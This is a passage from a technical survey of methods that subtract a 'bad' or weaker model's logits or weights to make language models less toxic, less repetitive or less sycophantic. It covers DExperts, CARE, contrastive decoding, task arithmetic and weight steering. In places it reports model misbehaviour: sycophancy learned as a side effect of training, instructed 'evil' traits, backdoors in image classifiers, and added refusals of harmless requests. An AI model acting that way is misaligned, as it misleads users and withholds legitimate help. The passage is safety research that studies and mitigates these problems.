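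Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless responses rose from 71% with an ordinary safety instruction to 92%. Subtracting the logits produced with a handwritten harmful instruction gave 84%. Models with thorough safety training gained almost nothing because they already refused nearly every request in these tests.

The safe prompt was essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and subtracted the harmful-prompt logits from those of the unprompted model, only 10% to 23% of responses were harmless. Both models they tested had been fine-tuned without safety examples, so there was no safe alternative to steer towards. Liu and colleagues had found the same weakness on a smaller scale in GPT-2 when they tried to get positive text by subtracting negative text.

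General ability changed little on average, although one of the three models tested, Guanaco-7B, won 85% of comparisons on everyday instructions, down from 92%. Those tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the most likely form of overcorrection here. Liu and colleagues and Dekoninck and colleagues both acknowledge that reversing the sign of corrections like these can weaken a model's safety.

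### Correcting only when a guard detects harm

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, and a correction that runs all the time can spoil the answers to them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *CARE* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their bad model was a version without safety restrictions, given an unsafe instruction. Subtracting its logits at full strength cut harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score for answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

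The formula probably explains much of this collapse. Hu and colleagues subtract the bad model's logits from the main model's without adding anything back. At full strength, the logits cancel wherever the two models agree, which they mostly do on harmless questions. In the earlier example, this rule would raise the probability of "their" from 0.1 to 0.3. An absurd word that both models gave the same tiny probability would score as high as "their" and higher than "her". DExperts avoids this because it keeps the full base logits when the expert and anti-expert agree. Zhang and colleagues also subtract without adding anything back, and found that safety rose and then fell as they increased the strength. They recommend subtracting only 40% to 50% of the harmful-prompt logits.

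CARE, which Hu and colleagues built in response, applies the correction only where a separate guard model detects harm. It withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds a problem, CARE deletes the withheld tokens and generates them again with the correction on, up to five times. Harmful responses fell to 4.6%, lower than with constant correction, and a judge preferred CARE's answers to GPT-4o's in 49.6% of comparisons. The user has to wait for 40 tokens before seeing any text, and CARE doesn't correct harm that the guard misses.

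Hu and colleagues then tried the same system without a bad model. When the guard detected a problem, the main model wrote a short criticism of its own answer and continued from there. This version produced 4.5% harmful responses and had a quality score of 56.0. Once the guard had found the right place to intervene, subtracting a bad model was no safer than self-criticism and reduced answer quality more.

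Work on constant correction has also continued. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes *SafeInfer*, a method that first adds a safety vector to the model's internal activations and then combines the output distributions of several language models.

### Reducing the cost of extra models

Running three models of the same size takes about three times the memory and time of running one. Dekoninck and colleagues save time by drafting several tokens with one part of a formula, then checking them all at once with the slower parts. This cut the number of model runs by up to 64% without changing the distribution of the output.

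*Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also saves memory, by building the expert and anti-expert into the base model. Its method, Otter, adds new units to each layer. These units take input from the original ones but don't feed back into them, so the base model's logits stay the same and a single run produces all the necessary logits. A LoRA adapter would not work here because it changes the original output.

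On the GPT-2 task, Otter reduced memory use from 3.05 to 1.27 times that of the base model, and running time from 2.97 to 1.03 times. Its toxicity probability was 0.119, compared with 0.128 for DExperts, but its perplexity was higher, at 38.6 against 32.4.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a much simpler version, leaving GPT-2 unchanged and training only an additional output layer. This still cut the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.252, with a perplexity of 44.8. GPT-2's internal activations must therefore already have contained much of the information needed to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones.

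## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model

DExperts needs a model trained to be toxic. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) instead subtracts an ordinary but weaker language model (the "amateur") from the main one (the "expert"). Small models make many of the same mistakes as large ones, such as repeating themselves and drifting off topic, but more often. The gap between the two models' probabilities is therefore a rough guide to which tokens to avoid, and it requires no labeled text or extra training.

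### The rule and its plausibility limit

At each step, a candidate token x gets the score:

score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

A token's score is the logarithm of the expert's probability for it divided by the amateur's, so a token scores well if the expert gives it many times the probability that the amateur does. A plausibility limit excludes any token whose expert probability is less than a tenth of that of the expert's most likely token. Beam search then looks for the continuation with the highest total score.

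As in DExperts, the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. The table shows the effect with invented probabilities. No other token in the example has an expert probability above 0.06.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 | 4.61 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 1.39 |

Without a limit, B would score highest. The limit removes every token with a probability below 0.06, a tenth of A's, which leaves A and C. C scores higher than A because the amateur gives A almost as much probability as the expert does.

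Li and colleagues found a real case of the same problem. Their expert gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability was nearly 40,000 times lower, so the token had the highest score. Without the limit, the perplexity of the generated text rose from 18 to about 200,000.

The limit also keeps wrong tokens from outscoring obviously correct ones. After "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many wrong endings could score higher. But no other ending has even a tenth of that probability, so the limit excludes them all.

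### The original experiments

The early results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models that had no instruction tuning and repeated themselves far more than later ones. Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 Small (about 100 million), and OPT-13B with OPT-125M. The models generated 256-token continuations from the first 32 words of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories.

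The table gives GPT-2 XL's results on Wikipedia. Diversity is low when a text repeats itself, and coherence measures how similar the continuation is to the opening. MAUVE compares the generated texts as a group with human ones. Higher is better for all three.

| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
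| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Crowdworkers judged the contrastive text more coherent than text from nucleus sampling in 71% of these comparisons and less coherent in 20%. With OPT-13B, the figures were 56% and 24%. The advantage in fluency was smaller, and for GPT-2 XL's stories the crowdworkers chose the nucleus sampling text slightly more often.

Subtracting the weaker model's score corrects the expert's bias toward repetitive text. On Wikipedia, the expert gave repetitive text an average log-likelihood of −0.79 per token and human text −3.20, so searching for the most probable text leads to repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, with 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human text. However, it hardly distinguished human text from randomly sampled text, which scored 0.59.

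The best results came from pairing the largest expert in a model family with the smallest amateur. An amateur larger than the expert made the text worse. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, was too weak an amateur and lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that it makes too many mistakes of its own to reveal the expert's.

Contrastive decoding also failed at summarisation, where subtracting a small summarisation model gave worse summaries than ordinary beam search. Both models' most probable summaries were already good, so the subtraction penalised the small model's good choices.

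### Reducing repetition without an amateur

Using a second model may not be the best way to reduce repetition. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses only the main model. Contrastive search considers the five or six most probable tokens and penalises each one according to how closely its internal representation resembles that of any earlier token.

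Four graders compared GPT-2 XL's continuations of 150 openings, one from each method, and chose the one that seemed more likely to be written by a human. They preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the type of text, and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE scores, however, with 92 on news against 84 for contrastive search. Su helped develop contrastive search, but the gap in the graders' preferences is large, and the contrastive-decoding texts came from Li and colleagues' own release.

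Some of those texts still contained loops, including a passage about the Korean War that ended in the word "company" repeated dozens of times. The plausibility limit may be partly responsible. Once the expert gives the repeated token a probability above 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that probability, so the repeated token is the only candidate, whatever the amateur predicts.

### Gains and losses on reasoning tasks

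*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) uses a softer version of the rule. It takes the anti-expert-only rule from DExperts, replaces the toxic model with a weak one, and adds the plausibility limit. The strength of the contrast is called β. In the earlier example, β = 0.5 multiplies each expert probability by the square root of its ratio. A gets a weight of 0.66 and C gets 0.40, so A remains the most likely token. As β grows, the rule approaches the original one, which ranks C highest. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) combines the softer form with the draft-and-check technique that Dekoninck and colleagues used to save time.

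O'Brien and Lewis paired LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The table compares contrastive decoding at β = 0.5 with greedy search, or with ordinary ranking for multiple-choice tests.

| Task | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 84.2% | 87.4% |
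| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Plain arithmetic | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.2% | 69.9% |

These scores are also dated, since the much smaller LLaDA-8B did better on grade-school maths even before its Pivot-SD training. The pattern of gains and losses is more informative. Contrastive decoding helped most where the model had to work through several steps, and it reduced copying from the question. It did not consistently help when the model had to answer GSM8K without writing out its reasoning. It slightly reduced accuracy on facts and simple arithmetic. Smaller experts also lost accuracy on commonsense questions, and the 30-billion-parameter model fell from 66.4% to 62.8% on one test.

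A stronger correction (higher β) could undo the gain. On GSM8K, accuracy reached 57.7% at β = 0.25 but fell to 44.6% at β = 1, well below greedy search's accuracy.

The choice of amateur mattered as much as the strength. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered GSM8K accuracy to 49.9%, while a checkpoint of the same model from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. O'Brien and Lewis also used LLaMA-65B as its own amateur by prompting it with incorrect worked solutions, but this raised accuracy only to 52.0%. The model still solved 41% of the problems with those prompts, so they had not made it a very bad model.

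### Why the errors must match

Experiments on image generation give the clearest account of which weak models are useful. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, ran a weaker model alongside the main one and combined their outputs at each step:

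guided output = main output + (w − 1) × (main output − weak output)

They call this autoguidance. At w = 1 the weak model has no effect, and at w = 2 the result is twice the main model's output, minus the weak model's output. The formula corresponds to the softer language-model rule with β = w − 1, but the images do not follow the combined distribution exactly.

They argue that the training loss heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to any training image, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. A weaker version trained on the same task spreads its probability even more widely in roughly the same places, so moving away from its output leads back towards realistic images.

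A small calculation shows why the errors must be of the same kind. Suppose the correct red and blue values for a pixel are (10, 10), and the main model produces (11, 10). If the weak model makes the same error, but twice as large, it produces (12, 10), and at w = 2 the guided output is (10, 10), which is correct. If the weak model instead gets blue wrong and produces (10, 12), the guided output is (12, 8), which doubles the error in red and introduces one in blue.

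Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging copies of a good image model, either with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units, or with extra noise in the input. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The undamaged model scored 2.56.

| Damage to main model | Damage to weak model | FID without guidance | Best FID with guidance |
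|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | Noise | 4.98 | No improvement |
| Noise | Dropout | 3.96 | No improvement |

Guidance restored the original model's quality when the weak model had the same kind of damage as the model it guided, even though the weak models alone scored 15.00 and 9.73. When the kinds of damage differed, turning guidance off worked best.

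Autoguidance also improved the undamaged model, reducing its FID from 2.56 to 1.34 when the guide was a smaller version with a sixteenth of the training. A guide that was only less trained gave 1.51, and one that was only smaller gave 2.13, so most of the benefit came from the shorter training. This fits the finding that a barely trained LLaMA model was a better amateur than a fully trained one.

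Karras and colleagues report that artificially damaging the main model to produce a guide "did not work at all". Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, nevertheless tried to avoid training a second model by running the main one again with dropout switched on. They argue that the two versions must share weaknesses because they share weights. But FID was 2.57, against 2.56 with no guidance, and a second measure of image quality worsened from 68.6 to 90.1. Gu and Hou call the method a viable proof of concept, but their measurements show no gain, probably because dropout causes errors that the intact model does not make.

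Removing information from the input can produce a better-matched amateur. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions about recordings. The amateur is the same model without the recording, so it guesses from the text of the question. Subtracting its logits penalises answers that the main model might have guessed from the question alone.

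Subtracting a weaker model therefore helps reduce faults that diminish as models improve, such as repetition, but not harmful habits that both models have to the same degree. If the stronger model flatters users more than the weaker one, subtracting the weaker one makes flattery more likely.

### Using the subtraction to write training data

Contrastive decoding can also produce text for training other models. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a chat model as the expert and its pretrained version, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, as the amateur. Their method, CoDIT, is meant to cancel the knowledge that the two versions share and emphasise what the later training added. They generated answers to about 250,000 user requests and fine-tuned other models on those answers.

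Across nine pairs of teacher and student models, the average score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 45.3 with the teacher's ordinary answers to 48.9 with CoDIT, as graded by GPT-4o. When the newer GPT-5.5 graded seven of the pairs on 300 of the questions, the average gain was only 1.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the same pairs under GPT-4o on the full test. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the average win rate rose by 5.1 points, but longer answers explain part of that gain, which falls to 3.4 points after correcting for length.

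The answers themselves were no better, according to a separate AI judge, so Ichinose and colleagues looked for the explanation in the students' weights. If the later training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ, then:

log p_after(x) − log p_before(x) ≈ Δθ · ∇ log p_before(x)

The right-hand side is large when a training step on token x would move the weights in the same direction as the teacher's later training. CoDIT therefore favours tokens that change a student's weights in the way the teacher's changed. In a test with Olmo 3, the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's weight changes was 0.149 with CoDIT and 0.132 with ordinary answers, where 1 would mean the same direction. The effect is in the predicted direction but small.

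None of this shows that CoDIT makes models safer, since Ichinose and colleagues did not examine whether the answers were harmful and leave safety alignment to future work. The subtraction amplifies whatever the later training changed. If that training taught the teacher to refuse some harmless requests, the generated data may contain even more of these refusals.

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) did measure a harmful behaviour in *UniDetox*, but their amateur was a deliberately toxic model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on hate speech, generated text by subtracting this toxic version from the original, and trained other models on that text. LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability fell from 58% to 29%. Training on ordinary GPT-2 text left it at 57%, so the subtraction caused nearly all of the reduction.

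The improvement came with a drop in LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.3%, though ordinary GPT-2 text alone had lowered it to 37.8%. The model's continuations also became much less varied. The subtraction changed the politics of the generated text as well. A classifier labelled 45% of it left-leaning, down from 51%, and 30% right-leaning, up from 23%. Lu and colleagues regard this as a move towards balance, but nobody had selected the hate speech for that purpose.

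In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a toxic model to help rewrite existing hateful text. A 3-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, while a toxic 0.5-billion-parameter model determined which tokens to suppress. GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability was 48% after training on text rewritten with instructions alone, and 26% when the rewriting also used the toxic model. But with a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the toxic model made almost no difference, perhaps because the larger model could already follow the instructions well.

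## Subtracting the weights of a model trained to misbehave

DExperts and contrastive decoding run at least one extra model for every token. A developer can avoid this extra computation by subtracting the bad model's weights once, before deployment. The result is a single model with the original size and speed.

### Task vectors and their negation

The method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If a model has weights θ_pre before fine-tuning and θ_ft after it, the task vector is:

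τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model again. To weaken what the fine-tuning taught, Ilharco and colleagues subtract a multiple of τ instead:

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

If toxic fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then λ = 0.5 moves that weight to 0.485.

For small changes, a model's logits respond roughly linearly to its weights. If adding τ changes a token's logit from z_pre to z_ft, then subtracting λτ should change it by λ times as much in the other direction:

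z_new ≈ z_pre − λ(z_ft − z_pre) = (1 + λ) z_pre − λ z_ft

This is the anti-expert-only rule from DExperts, with a = λ. Ilharco and colleagues found a similar correspondence in fine-tuned image models, where the accuracy from averaging two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy from averaging their outputs. The approximation gets worse as the change in weights grows. Weight subtraction also has no plausibility limit to exclude absurd tokens.

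Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* why the two models need a shared starting point. Reordering a network's internal units along with their connections doesn't change the function it computes, so two separately trained networks can behave alike even when the weights at the same position in each are unrelated. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point keeps each unit in roughly the same role, so the weights being subtracted correspond to each other.

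### Less toxic text from GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting task vector. They then generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with a toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check for side effects.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
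|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Moving the weights in a random direction had no effect, so the direction of the toxic vector mattered. The advantage over training on non-toxic comments is less certain, because the difference between 8 toxic texts and 18 is close to what chance could produce. Perplexity rose only slightly because Ilharco and colleagues tried subtraction strengths from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original.

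Gradient ascent had no such limit on its strength, which made it look worse than necessary. In a separate experiment on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues scaled back the change from gradient ascent by mixing the resulting weights with the original ones. The mixed models forgot the unwanted task with less damage to other abilities than negated task vectors caused, so much of the collapse came from moving the weights too far in a useful direction.

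In the image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues also found that the more fine-tuning had improved a model's accuracy on a task, the more accuracy fell when they subtracted the vector. If a model already does something well, further training on it changes little, so the difference in weights is a poor guide to what to remove. This weakness matters for alignment because the habits developers most want to remove are often ones the model already has.

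That weakness may not apply to every kind of bad behaviour. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers trained on corrupted data. Some had a backdoor: a small pattern added to any image made the classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. They trained each classifier further on a small set of new images with the same corruption, then subtracted the resulting change in weights. This nearly eliminated the backdoors with little loss of accuracy on clean images. For backdoors, they subtracted only as much as was needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 1%, whereas Ilharco and colleagues subtracted as much as they could without an unacceptable loss of other abilities.

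### What else the subtraction removes

Like the anti-expert in DExperts, a model fine-tuned on toxic comments learns their style and subjects as well as their toxicity, so negating its task vector also pushes the main model away from that style and those subjects. DExperts uses a second model trained on harmless comments to offset this, which plain negation lacks.

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant part of the toxic vector before subtracting it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on toxic text and collected seven other fine-tuned versions of it. Those had been trained for unrelated tasks, such as physics or following instructions, so whatever they shared with the toxic version was unlikely to be toxicity.

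Damirchi and colleagues compared fine-tunes one weight matrix at a time. Fine-tuning a matrix changes the layer's output along certain directions, and they measured the angles between the directions from different fine-tunes. The squared cosine of the angle is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a direction as shared if this value exceeded 0.85, which for two fine-tunes means an angle below about 23 degrees. They then removed the shared directions from the toxic vector and subtracted the remainder from the model.

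The table gives toxicity on two benchmarks and the average accuracy on four tests of maths, reasoning, knowledge and multilingual question answering. The range in the third row covers two edits, one for each toxic dataset.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unshared part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |
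| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

Subtracting only the unshared part reduced toxicity much further and did less damage. Model Surgery, an earlier method that locates the rows of weights associated with toxicity, did about as well overall. Damirchi and colleagues took the results for competing methods from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Their own comparison of different collections of fine-tunes is better evidence for the explanation. As they increased the strength of the subtraction, general ability fell fastest when they had only two other fine-tunes to compare against, and it fell more slowly as they added more fine-tunes.

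Another experiment tested image classifiers on datasets whose own task vectors had been left out. Adding only the parts that the other tasks' vectors had in common gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 58.3% for adding the whole vectors. The shared parts therefore contain generally useful changes, which a developer would not want to subtract.

However, the method can exclude an irrelevant direction from the subtraction only if another fine-tune in the collection has learned it too. If none of the seven had learned to write like an angry commenter, that style would remain in the "toxic" part and disappear along with the toxicity.

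Developers can also try to limit how much the bad model differs from the original in ways unrelated to its misbehavior. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes one such method, SKU. SKU trains the bad model on harmful answers to harmful requests, and on harmful answers picked at random from other requests, so that the vector depends less on particular pairs of question and answer. A third term in the loss preserves performance on ordinary tasks. The developer then subtracts the whole vector (λ = 1).

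### When stronger negation stops being selective

A simple argument suggests that gentle negation should do little harm. Song and Zheng assume that a trained model sits near a low point of its loss, where the slope is almost zero, and that the loss curves no more sharply than some limit L. Under these assumptions, subtracting λτ raises the loss on the original training task by at most:

(L/2) × λ² × ‖τ‖²

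Here ‖τ‖ is the length of the task vector. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples this limit on the damage. The unwanted behaviour has no such low point at the original weights, so at first it should weaken in proportion to λ. The first increases in λ therefore do little damage, and later ones do more damage for the same benefit.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured how this trade-off develops in models that match images with text. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the similarity between images and written descriptions, then calculated an edit to another model's last layer to reverse that change, without subtracting weights directly. The method works between models with different architectures but needs sample images and their category names.

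At a strength of 0.5, the edit lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the task it was meant to remove and by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100, an unrelated image test. Raising the strength to 1 lowered accuracy by another 12.2 points on the target task and another 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. Beyond that, accuracy on the target and on the unrelated tests fell together, so the edit was degrading the model as a whole. Near complete removal, lowering target accuracy by the last eight points also lowered accuracy on the unrelated test by 25 points.

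Park and Cho also tested ordinary weight subtraction at full strength within a single model. It lowered the score on the target task by 30.1 points and on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, by only 1.6, but it lowered the score on CIFAR-100 by 13.4. Ilharco and colleagues had checked their image classifiers for side effects only on ImageNet, a check that would have missed most of the damage here.

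These experiments removed the ability to recognise things such as road signs or satellite images. A habit like flattery may be harder to separate from a model's other abilities, so the strengths do not carry over to language models.

### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering, the method in Fierro and Roger's *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), deals with style and format by training two models, one to learn a trait and the other to learn its opposite. The difference between their weights gives the direction to add or subtract.

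They start with a set of simple questions and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model. One version of the prompt asks for the trait, such as flattery, and another asks for the opposite. The model answers the questions under each prompt. Fierro and Roger then delete the prompts and train one LoRA adapter on each set of answers, so that each version learns to behave that way without being told. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the direction for the trait is:

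w = θ₊ − θ₋

To weaken the trait, they subtract a multiple of w from the original model or from another model fine-tuned from it.

Suppose, for example, that training on flattering answers moves the model 3 units towards the dataset's style and 2 units towards flattery, while training on candid answers moves it the same 3 units in style and 2 units away from flattery. Subtracting the second change from the first cancels the style and leaves 4 units of flattery. Subtracting half of this difference from the model's weights lowers flattery by 2 and leaves style unchanged, whereas subtracting an ordinary task vector would lower flattery by 2 and style by 3. Any other difference between the two sets of answers also remains. If the candid answers are shorter, subtracting the difference vector will also make the model's answers shorter.

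For small changes, subtracting a multiple of w has about the same effect as adding the candid model's logits and subtracting the flattering model's. This corresponds to the full DExperts rule, which uses both an expert and an anti-expert.

Fierro and Roger compared their method with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. Like their method, activation steering uses the contrast between answers that show the trait and answers that show the opposite. The vector is the average activation for the first set minus the average for the second.

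The first tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used questions that differed more from the training questions than those in earlier tests of activation steering did. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone.

A second sycophancy test used a model that had become sycophantic as a side effect of training on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. In the test problems, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering again counteracted the sycophancy better than activation steering.

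For "evil" behaviour, Fierro and Roger steered the model towards the trait and asked it to choose between ethical and unethical actions. Weight steering carried over to these multiple-choice questions better when the model had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, the results depended heavily on the exact format of the question, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the model's reasoning.

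In their third set of tests, Fierro and Roger trained a model on grade-school maths problems that it should never refuse, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests written in the style of maths problems. They built the steering direction from a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the maths training also worked surprisingly well, so a developer who can still change the training data may have little need to edit the weights afterwards.

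### How the method fared in other hands

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested contrastive weight steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They instructed each model to be evil, invent facts or be sycophantic, then measured how far an edit to the weights could suppress the trait despite the instruction. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less of the trait. The last column shows accuracy on grade-school maths after contrastive steering. Without any edit, accuracy was 77.1% for Llama and 78.5% for Qwen.

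| Model and trait | No edit | Activation steering | Task vector | Contrastive steering | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.2% |
| Llama, inventing facts | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.6% |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 15.7% |
| Qwen, inventing facts | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 74.6% |
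| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 80.4% |

Contrastive steering suppressed the trait more than activation steering or an ordinary task vector in all six cases, but in two of them it almost destroyed the model's ability to do maths. Ordinary task vectors never brought maths accuracy below 75.6%.

The way Perin and colleagues chose the strength probably contributed to the collapse. They picked the multiple of w that added the most of a trait while keeping the answers coherent, then reversed its sign to suppress the trait. For evil behaviour in Qwen, they used 14 times w. Adding that much left maths accuracy at 76.7%, but subtracting it cut accuracy to 15.7%. Some of the method's advantage in suppressing traits may also come from these high strengths.

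Perin and colleagues' own method, which needs no fine-tuning, did not collapse in the reversed settings. They prompt the model to show a trait and its opposite, and take the average difference in activations, as in activation steering. They then convert this vector into a permanent change to the weights of several layers, designed so that typical inputs push each layer's output along the vector. The change is 3% to 5% of the size of the matrix it alters. It reduced trait scores to between 0.1 and 14.6, and maths accuracy never fell by more than 5.9 points, so prompting the model to misbehave was enough to find a usable direction in the weights.

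That direction affected more than one trait. Suppressing invented facts in Llama also lowered the scores for evil behaviour, from 95.4 to 26.2, and sycophancy, from 92.1 to 50.6. The test itself may partly explain this. The models misbehaved because a system prompt told them to, so an edit that made them ignore such prompts would lower every score.

Damage can also build up when developers remove several traits at once. Llama's maths accuracy stayed above 75% when Perin and colleagues subtracted any one of the three ordinary task vectors, but fell to 32.9% when they subtracted all three.

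### Limits of the evidence

Fierro and Roger describe their tasks as simple and controlled. They tested only one way of combining weights and one kind of activation steering, and they did not try preventative steering, which applies the correction during training. They also measured side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests.

Results from Perin and colleagues suggest that such tests can miss severe damage. When contrastive steering cut Qwen's maths accuracy to 15.7%, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 71.8% to 70.9%. Picking one of four options is much easier than writing out a solution, so a developer who relied on MMLU would have thought the edited model was almost intact.

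Fierro and Roger also point out that people have to recognise a trait before they can collect answers that show it and answers that show its opposite. The resulting direction may therefore capture only misbehaviour that people can detect, and subtracting it could leave subtler kinds in place. The same doubt applies when they use these directions to monitor a model's training. Weight steering did generalise from simple questions to quite different ones, but they consider it unclear how far this extends.

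## Bad models as the source of rejected answers

Like contrastive weight steering, preference training contrasts good and bad behaviour, but it needs only the models' answers, not their weights. It makes a good answer more likely relative to a bad answer to the same prompt. Anything that produces text can supply the bad answer, including a model whose weights are private.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

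A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(m)

m = β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of one answer, so the margin m grows as training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as that number approaches 1. With a large β, small changes in probability make the loss small, so the model stays closer to the reference.

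Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −42 to −47. With β = 0.1, the margin m is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. The loss is then 0.40, compared with 0.69 at the start, when the two models were identical and m was zero.

The loss pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength, β × (1 − σ(m)). In the example, this strength falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.033. A pair therefore has less influence once the model separates its two answers, whereas gradient ascent on a bad answer does not weaken in this way. But the loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 3 and the rejected answer's by 10, m would again be 0.7 even though the chosen answer had become less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

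The choice of rejected answer determines what the model can learn from a pair. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so any opening that the two answers share cancels out of the margin. If a wrong solution matches the right one until the last step, the whole training signal comes from that step and what follows. If the rejected answer is gibberish, the model can reduce the loss by learning to avoid gibberish.

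### Learning from the gap between two weak models

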